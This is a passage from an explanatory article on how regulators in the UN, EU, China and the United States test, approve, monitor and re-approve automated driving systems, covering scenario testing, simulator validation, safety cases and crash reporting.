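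The European Commission's 2022 rules go somewhat further, covering nominal, critical and failure scenarios. For a cut-in, these might be an ordinary lane change with plenty of room, a sudden one with low sun dazzling the cameras, and one just after a radar fails. The critical group includes unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", so the maker cannot exclude a case merely because it is rare.

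A catalogue of scenarios can also miss entire types of event. If engineers check 10,000 recorded cut-ins and every one fits the catalogue, up to about 3 in 10,000 cut-ins could still be of a type they have not seen, according to the RAND formula. Recordings from one country may also be a poor guide to another where drivers leave smaller gaps.

### Tests that makers can see in advance

Once a test is public, a manufacturer can tune the vehicle to pass it. Volkswagen did this deliberately with diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test, as American regulators revealed in 2015. Software that learns from examples can become tuned to a test by accident if its training data include the published scenarios.

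An authority can publish the ranges and keep the exact values secret. Suppose an ADS fails in 5% of the concrete versions of a cut-in. If the authority picks 59 versions at random, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It may see none if it has used the same 59 for years. With random selection, two identical vehicles could get different results, so manufacturers would lose some of the certainty that is highly valued in American law. One solution would be to draw the values after the manufacturer has submitted its software and publish them once the test is over.

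### What a simulator has to prove

Only a simulator can run scenarios in such numbers, and its results are only as reliable as its models. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their toolchain (the programs that imitate the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic) is credible. UN guidelines from 2022 divided credibility into five parts: what the tools can do, how accurate they are, whether their data and code are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the purpose. The June 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also require manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations.

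The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports combining simulation with track and road tests, but it called the draft's credibility rules, which in some cases cover the qualifications of individual staff, "extremely prescriptive". It also complained that the draft has no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing might never end. The objection about staff is reasonable, since a well-qualified engineer can build a poor model. But regulators ask about people and procedures partly because they lack a good measure of the result, and the Alliance did not propose one.

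Such a measure is fairly easy to write for the physical part of a cut-in. Engineers could run 50 cut-ins on a track, repeat them in the simulator and compare the smallest gap between the vehicles in each pair of runs. The rule might require the two gaps to agree within half a metre in 95% of pairs.

Simulated people are much harder to check. The simplest method replays a recording of real traffic and replaces one of the drivers with the ADS. The other cars repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ADS does. If the ADS brakes at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds where the human held a steady speed, it ends up 9 metres further back than the human did. A recorded car following 8 metres behind drives through it, and the simulator reports a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

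Simulators can instead use models of drivers who react, but these models are trained mostly on ordinary traffic and may give way too often. Suppose one real driver in 100 forces a way in when the gap closes, but only one simulated driver in 1,000 does. The simulator will then produce only a tenth as many of these conflicts as real traffic would. The results will make the ADS look even better if its maker uses the same model to move the simulated cars and to predict their movements, because the ADS's predictions will then seldom be wrong.

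Engineers cannot check a simulated driver by repeating the run, as they do with brakes, because they cannot ask a driver who cut in on the road to do it again with the ADS 5 metres closer. They can compare simulated and real traffic statistically, for instance by how often drivers abandon a lane change, but this works worst for rare behaviour, which causes many of the crashes. An authority should therefore ask for results with several driver models, including deliberately aggressive ones. If the vehicle passes with one model and fails with another, the simulations have not shown whether it behaves safely.

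### Software trained as a single model

In traditional driving software, each part passes information to the next. One part finds the objects around the vehicle, another predicts their movements, a third plans a path, and the last steers and brakes. The maker can divide a requirement among them. For example, if the vehicle must respond within half a second when another car cuts in, the software might have 0.2 seconds to detect the sideways movement, 0.2 to predict that the car is coming in and 0.1 to start braking. Engineers can test each part against its own limit and, if the vehicle reacts late, use the logs to find which part was slow.

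End-to-end software is a single learned model that turns camera images more or less directly into a path. It may contain nothing that corresponds to "detected a car moving sideways", so a 0.2-second limit would have nothing to apply to. The usual remedy for a late reaction is to train the model on more cut-ins. That can also change how it behaves at zebra crossings, for example, so the maker has to repeat all its other tests.

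Approval paperwork is still designed for systems made of separate parts. In the form attached to its 2022 rules, the European Commission asks for a description of how the maker determined the system's logic and a block diagram of the software, which could be a single box for an end-to-end model.

Some developers are trying to recover the lost information. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a reason for each path it plans, such as slowing for a car that is merging. Its developers had to train it further to make the reasons and the paths agree. Investigators could therefore be misled, since a model can produce a sensible reason that had little to do with its choice. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the company trains its system as a whole, but the system still outputs objects and a road layout that engineers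 can check.

Separate parts do not guarantee safety either. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe was built this way, and its faults included one part discarding what another had already observed. An authority can test an end-to-end vehicle from outside, just as a driving examiner judges a learner by how they drive. But the authority then needs far more scenarios, because it cannot use knowledge of the parts to identify redundant ones. The simulator also has to produce convincing camera images, whereas separate planning software can be tested with a simple list of objects.

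### From a Turing test to Molly

The ITU focus group that set the two driving goals in 2019 wanted a kind of Turing test for the road, but this seems never to have become a test with a pass mark. The group worked instead on monitoring vehicles in use and on what those vehicles should record. In December 2021 it approved *Automated driving safety data protocol*, a technical report with no binding force.

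The report is built around the Molly problem, which the Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised as an alternative to trolley problems. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl called Molly while she is crossing the road alone, and nobody else sees it. The problem is to decide what should happen next.

Sebastian Krügel, Matthias Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, the group's chairman, surveyed people about three things the vehicle might do: stop at the scene, call the police and record what happened. The great majority thought that automated vehicles should and would do all three. People judged a crash morally worse if the vehicle lacked these abilities, even when that made no difference to the victim. They were less willing to pay for the technology than to say they wanted it, so the ITU report suggests that regulation may be needed.

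Before it can do any of this, the vehicle has to detect that it has hit someone. Hitting a 20-kilogram child at 30 km/h slows a 2-tonne car by only about 0.3 km/h, which its motion sensors could fail to distinguish from a bump in the road. It would need cameras, microphones or contact sensors to confirm a collision. The June 2026 proposal on the UN rules would require images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. At 30 km/h, the first 7 seconds would cover the last 58 metres before the car reached Molly. But if a collision has to trigger the recording, a vehicle that fails to detect hitting her may save nothing.

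The ITU report also lists what a developer should be able to explain. Investigators would want to know whether and when the vehicle observed Molly, when it classified her as a pedestrian, how it predicted her movements and how accurate the predictions were. They would also ask what other hazards it was tracking, and why it hit her anyway. The developer might be able to show, with good answers, that no better outcome was possible.

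These questions apply equally well to a cut-in. They are stricter than any pass mark, because a vehicle that did the right thing for the wrong reason would not satisfy them. They also assume that the software works in separate steps. An end-to-end model may not classify Molly as a pedestrian at any definite moment, even if it brakes for her. Its developer could replay the recording with Molly removed, or a metre further away, and see whether the planned path changes. That would show what the model responded to, though not in the terms the report uses.

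Without witnesses, the operator's account may be the only one. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from operators' written descriptions and found that these can leave out important facts. In 26 crashes, the contact damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the text in only 7. In 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the description mentioned neither the airbag nor any other sign that the crash was worth reporting. In Molly's case, investigators would need the sensor data itself, not the company's summary.

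## Who judges the proof, before and after vehicles reach the road

Even when a manufacturer submits track results, millions of simulated cut-ins and years of crash records, the authority still has to decide whether they show that the vehicle is safe enough to approve. The UN rules require the manufacturer to explain in writing why the evidence supports that conclusion. Sidley called this document, the safety case, the "center of gravity" of the draft.

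### A safety case for a school bus

A safety case starts from one broad claim, that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. The authors divide it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. For a robotaxi that meets a stopped school bus, a fragment might look like this:

- Claim: the car does not pass a school bus while its stop arm is out.
- Argument: the car can pass illegally only if its cameras miss the arm or its software moves off in spite of it. If both are rare enough, illegal passes are too.
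- Evidence about the cameras: the software recognised the arm in all of 3,000 recordings that the engineers had kept out of its training.
- Evidence about moving off: in 10,000 simulated stops, the car never started too early.

By the formula in the last section, 3,000 recordings without a miss put the true miss rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day could still pass one illegally every two days. A reviewer may therefore accept all the evidence and still object that misses are not rare enough. The reviewer may also notice that every recording shows a bus in full daylight, which weakens the claim by leaving doubt about performance in poorer light. Recordings made at dusk could remove that doubt.

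A more serious doubt is that another feature could override the stop. Suppose the software also has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses, and the simulated stops never triggered it. On the road, the cameras detect the arm correctly, but the feature treats the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drives on. Waymo traced some of its illegal passes in 2025 to a conflict of this kind. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, because the claim can be false even though all the evidence for it is true. More recordings would not resolve it, so the manufacturer has to stop other features from overriding the stop, add a claim that none of them can, and support that claim with tests in which other features conflict with the stop.

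The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the testing company UL published in 2020. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the topics that a safety case must address, with prompts about hazards and common mistakes, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no driving tests, minimum mileage or figure for acceptable risk. The prompts make safety-case writers less likely to forget a whole class of hazard. They help less with hazards that arise from combining two features that each work properly alone, because only somebody who knows the software would think of that combination.

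The UN rules use the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but an authority can refuse approval if it finds the case unconvincing. The draft also required an independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation reasonably asked whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, and who is responsible if a reviewer passes a case and a fault emerges later. The question of responsibility will matter most to potential reviewers.

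### The company behind the argument

No assessor can check everything. Suppose a safety case has 2,000 claims and each takes two hours to examine properly. Examining them all would take one person 4,000 hours, or more than two years of work. If five of the claims have a serious flaw, an assessor who checks 200 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. An experienced assessor would pick the riskier claims and do better, but would still have to take most of the case on trust.

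That trust depends on how the company works, so the UN rules also require a safety management system. This is the company's set of procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, looking for hazards, checking suppliers and controlling changes. UN News reported that it must cover the full life cycle of the ADS and be audited. The NTSB found that Uber's test programme had no safety division or dedicated safety manager when its vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. A routine hazard review might have caught that the software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

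Auditing such a system is harder than requiring one. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority checks that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of the work, describes who is responsible for what, shows evidence of commitment, and explains how the company engages its staff in a culture of safety. A good writer could quickly draft a policy that meets many of these requirements.

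Recent proposals to change the guidance would make the audit easier still. One would delete the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training, so the assessor would only have to check that training plans exist. Another would replace "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". The drafters wanted to streamline the text, and guidance cannot weaken the regulation itself. But an assessor who followed the new wording could approve a hotline for safety concerns even if everyone was afraid to use it.

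### Certainty or coverage

The Alliance told NHTSA that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor". A company with excellent procedures can still build a vehicle that drives badly. The result depends on who carries out the process, and an outside reviewer only adds another person's judgement. With a fixed test, a vehicle that hits the dummy fails, however good its maker's paperwork is. The maker can also run the test beforehand and know whether the vehicle will pass. A fixed test protects the public as well as the industry, because under type approval a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to apply to, and may choose a lenient one.

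American law also requires safety standards to be objective. In 1972, when Chrysler challenged a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints, a federal appeals court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. The court sent the rule back because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. A requirement that a safety case be convincing would not meet the court's definition of objective.

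The argument for judgement is that fixed tests leave things out. A drafter writing a school bus test in 2024 would probably have required the car to approach a stopped bus and wait, and Waymo's cars might well have passed that test. Only Waymo knew that its software had a feature for clearing the way for buses. A safety case requires the company that knows the system to look for the system's weaknesses, and the company cannot excuse a danger it should have found by saying that nobody tested for it.

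However, the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. The inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the dangers that mattered. The people who wrote it had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety case writers could easily assume the same of an ADS that has driven millions of miles.

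American lawsuits give companies another reason to write a weak safety case. A good one records its authors' doubts, which an injured person's lawyer could obtain and read to a jury. The Alliance wants to keep internal safety analyses from counting as admissions in court. Complete protection would let a company hide a fault it knew about, but some protection seems necessary if engineers are to write down their worries.

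The Alliance also says that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft expects, and that the draft lacks a timetable, an appeals process and a way to settle disagreements. It still thinks that the safety case "should be the meaningful proof of safety". Without a review before deployment, the company would be the only judge of that proof until something went wrong. Elsewhere in its letter, the Alliance makes a better proposal. It says the demand for objectivity applies to federal vehicle standards, so NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate documentation regulation and audit them later. That would be weaker than approval, but it would force every company to write down its argument for safety.

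Fixed tests and safety cases have different weaknesses, and a regulator can use both. It could set a short list of tests that every vehicle must pass regardless of its safety case, such as stopping for a school bus while another feature directs the car to keep going, and use the safety case for everything else.

### What the UN, Europe, China and the United States chose

The UN rules rely mainly on judgement. The draft let each country decide whether to carry out confirmatory tests. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only receive an approved vehicle, and the British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting approval. A country can therefore have to accept a vehicle that nobody on its staff is able to assess. Regulation No. 185 is due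 to enter into force on 30 January 2027, but GlobalAutoRegs gives March as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, so the first applications could arrive before the authorities have agreed how to interpret them.

The EU's 2022 regulation gives authorities more detail. According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, it sets the parameters for the traffic scenarios, the criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and test results, and the data that manufacturers must report from vehicles in use. The approval authority, or a technical service (a testing body that acts for it), makes the assessment. The March 2026 amendment added a separate annex for automated valet parking. According to EUR-Lex, the annex contains both the requirements and the method of assessing them. It is the closest the EU comes to a list of fixed tests. Such a list works better in a car park at 30 km/h than in a city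 because there are far fewer kinds of situation to cover. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* predicts that the EU will soon bring Regulation No. 185 into its own approval system.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4 and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, so models already on sale will also have to meet it. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the benchmark is a "qualified and attentive human driver". This is close to the UN's phrase and just as hard to measure.

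On some points the Chinese standard is much more specific. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights and let the person intervene, and nobody can reactivate the system without restarting the vehicle. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. These rules come close to the ranking of stopping places suggested earlier, and a tester can check most of them on a track.

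In June the industry ministry said the national standard would strengthen user training to prevent misuse, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Testers could use the 398 traffic-law criteria from the Ministry of Public Security's research institute.

The United States chose fixed tests but does not have them yet. In January 2025, NHTSA acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards did not exist. On 30 July 2026, according to the law firm Hunton, it announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with a branch of SAE to gather data for the first such standards. The Alliance calls this work an active area of research. Hunton advised companies to treat the consortium as their chance to define the standards instead of waiting for NHTSA to impose them.

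NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that officials aim to finalise requirements for behavioural competencies, with tests, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year programme announced in July 2026 will still have about six months to run at that point, so NHTSA will have to write the tests from partial results or miss its deadline.

NHTSA also granted Zoox the first commercial exemption for robotaxis, which lets it deploy vehicles that do not meet all the federal standards. Hunton lists eight standards, on defrosting, windscreen wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection, none of which concerns how the vehicle drives. But one condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's automated driving system matures. NHTSA has thus gained something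 like a power to approve how Zoox's vehicles drive, because they lack ordinary equipment. Waymo runs thousands of cars with no such federal authorisation, since they are conventional models that still have this equipment. The law limits such an exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Zoox still needs permission from the states.

A second rule, issued on 31 July, lets a manufacturer obtain an exemption for vehicles it has already built. Companies can now start production while NHTSA is still deciding whether to let them operate commercially, which saves time but may make it harder for the agency to refuse.

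| | Who judges before deployment | Main basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The authority the manufacturer applies to | Safety case and audited safety management system | Due in force on 30 January 2027 |
| EU | A national authority or its technical service | Safety concept, set scenario parameters and tests | In force, last amended in March 2026 |
| China | The national authorities | Mandatory standard with more detail than the UN text | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 |
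| United States | The manufacturer, except for exempted vehicles | Existing standards for vehicle parts | No federal behavioural standard; comments on voluntary guidance open until July 2027 |

### What a company has to report

Approving a vehicle means predicting that it will be safe, and reports from the road are the main way to check that prediction. UL 4600 calls for companies to attach safety performance indicators to their claims. For the school bus, an indicator could be how many times per 1,000 stops a car moved off while the arm was still out. If the company claims fewer than one and its fleet records three, the claim is false and the company has to fix either the software or the safety argument.

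The UN texts require companies to monitor their vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The draft defined "significant" and "critical" occurrences, with thresholds in an annex, and the Alliance disputed two of these thresholds. One counts a crash if somebody needs "medical attention". The Alliance objected that this could include a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car that infers this from detecting an ambulance will often be wrong. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting, whose most urgent category depends on whether somebody went to hospital for treatment.

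A company can find out fairly easily whether an ambulance took somebody away, but it may never learn that a cyclist went home and saw a doctor two days later. A rule based on medical attention should therefore apply to what the company knows or could reasonably find out. This broader threshold would still produce a manageable number of reports. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury in 271.3 million miles, and 3 with serious or fatal injuries. At its recent pace of roughly 200 million miles a year, reporting every injury crash would produce about 135 reports a year. Reporting only those with serious or fatal injuries would produce about two, from which an authority would learn very little.

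The other threshold is whether a vehicle was towed away. The Alliance points out that slight damage to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive, so a tow may be a poor measure of how serious the crash was. Jang's comparison of crash types supports this, since the result for sideswipes reversed when only tows of the other vehicle were counted. Dropping the threshold would lose serious crashes along with trivial ones, so it would be better to keep it and have the company report which vehicle needed the tow and why.

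Neither threshold would catch a robotaxi that passes a school bus without touching anyone, so regulators also need indicators for such events. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested two candidates on recordings of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, distance to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

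Crashes are so rare that very few of the indicator's alarms would come before one. Suppose an alarm set at a given distance goes off before 80% of crashes and during 20% of ordinary stretches of driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one alarm in 25,000 comes before a crash. The indicator can be used to compare versions of the software, but not to identify a dangerous moment. If alarms rise by half in the week after an update, the company has a warning well before the crash figures change.

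Investigators also need the vehicle's records. Under the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs, they must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, and the vehicle's display must show when somebody switched the system on or off. The Alliance complained that the UN draft gives access to "authorized entities" without defining them, and worried about showing location data on the car's screen. The privacy concern is reasonable, but a cyclist knocked down by a Level 3 car must be able to establish whether the ADS or the person was driving, because that may determine whom she can sue.

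A report is useful only if it leads to changes. In the school bus case, the company would first trace the cause, then correct the software and the claim in its safety case, and use the indicator to check whether the correction worked. The authority could turn the event into a test for other manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that links monitoring and analysis to updates and continuous improvement, but removed the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a first meeting on 17 December 2026 for a UN task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which could help countries test for faults found elsewhere.

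### Who re-approves a changed driver

Waymo corrected the school bus software in all 3,067 vehicles within 12 days. The UN's next full round of amendments may not take effect until about 2030, and NHTSA's technical guidance on automated vehicles dates from 2017. Regulators therefore cannot update the rules for each new software version, and somebody has to decide which versions an existing approval covers.

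The school bus case supports both sides of this argument. If an authority had taken three months to approve each update, the correction would have been delayed, and at 1.5 illegal passes a week in Austin, about 20 more would have occurred. But an update in August 2025 had introduced the fault. A company that releases software every three weeks makes about 17 updates a year. If each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 29%.

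The UN rules exclude the hardest case, software that keeps changing itself while it drives, by prohibiting self-modifying AI, according to Mondaq. A UN document on AI summarised by GlobalAutoRegs says that retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment, and a controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates. Under that regulation, however, the manufacturer first assesses whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and so is the first to judge whether anyone else needs to review it.

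In a presentation described by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed going further in that direction by auditing how a company manages its AI, including its training data, validation, change control and monitoring. Authorities would then not have to re-approve each model update. This would be fast and would encourage companies to control changes carefully. But it has the weakness that the Alliance identified, because a well-run process can still release an update that drives worse.

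Fixed tests are more useful for updates than for the first approval. An authority could keep a library of scenarios, add one for every serious fault that any company reports, and require each new version to pass before release. At the speeds assumed in the last section, a thousand computers could run a million scenarios in about 17 minutes. The library would have missed the August fault if nobody had thought of that conflict between features, but it would stop that fault from returning in later versions. People would then have to review only the claims that the update affects. Engineers can often identify those claims when software is built in separate parts, but retraining a single learned model may affect every claim.

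The same ADS may drive ten models of car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have considered approving it as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. One assessment of a software change could then serve all ten models. The officials warned that the requirements would be hard to divide, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Some tests would still have to be done on the vehicle, because a van brakes differently from a small car.

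A company can also change what an automated driver does without new software, by extending its ODD. The Alliance does not want full recertification for incremental changes. That is sensible for adding a few similar streets, but adding freeways means handling road works at 65 mph, which Waymo's cars did badly even though they could drive in cities. An authority could require a new assessment whenever an extension introduces a situation that the safety case does not cover.

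No federal authority in the United States approves an automated driver before it is first used, so none re-approves it after a change. A company can send new software to its whole fleet overnight, and NHTSA usually becomes involved only when it suspects a defect. Zoox may be an exception if NHTSA uses the company's authorisations to examine new software as well as new places to drive. If an authorisation covered only the places, Zoox could replace the automated driver without NHTSA's approval.
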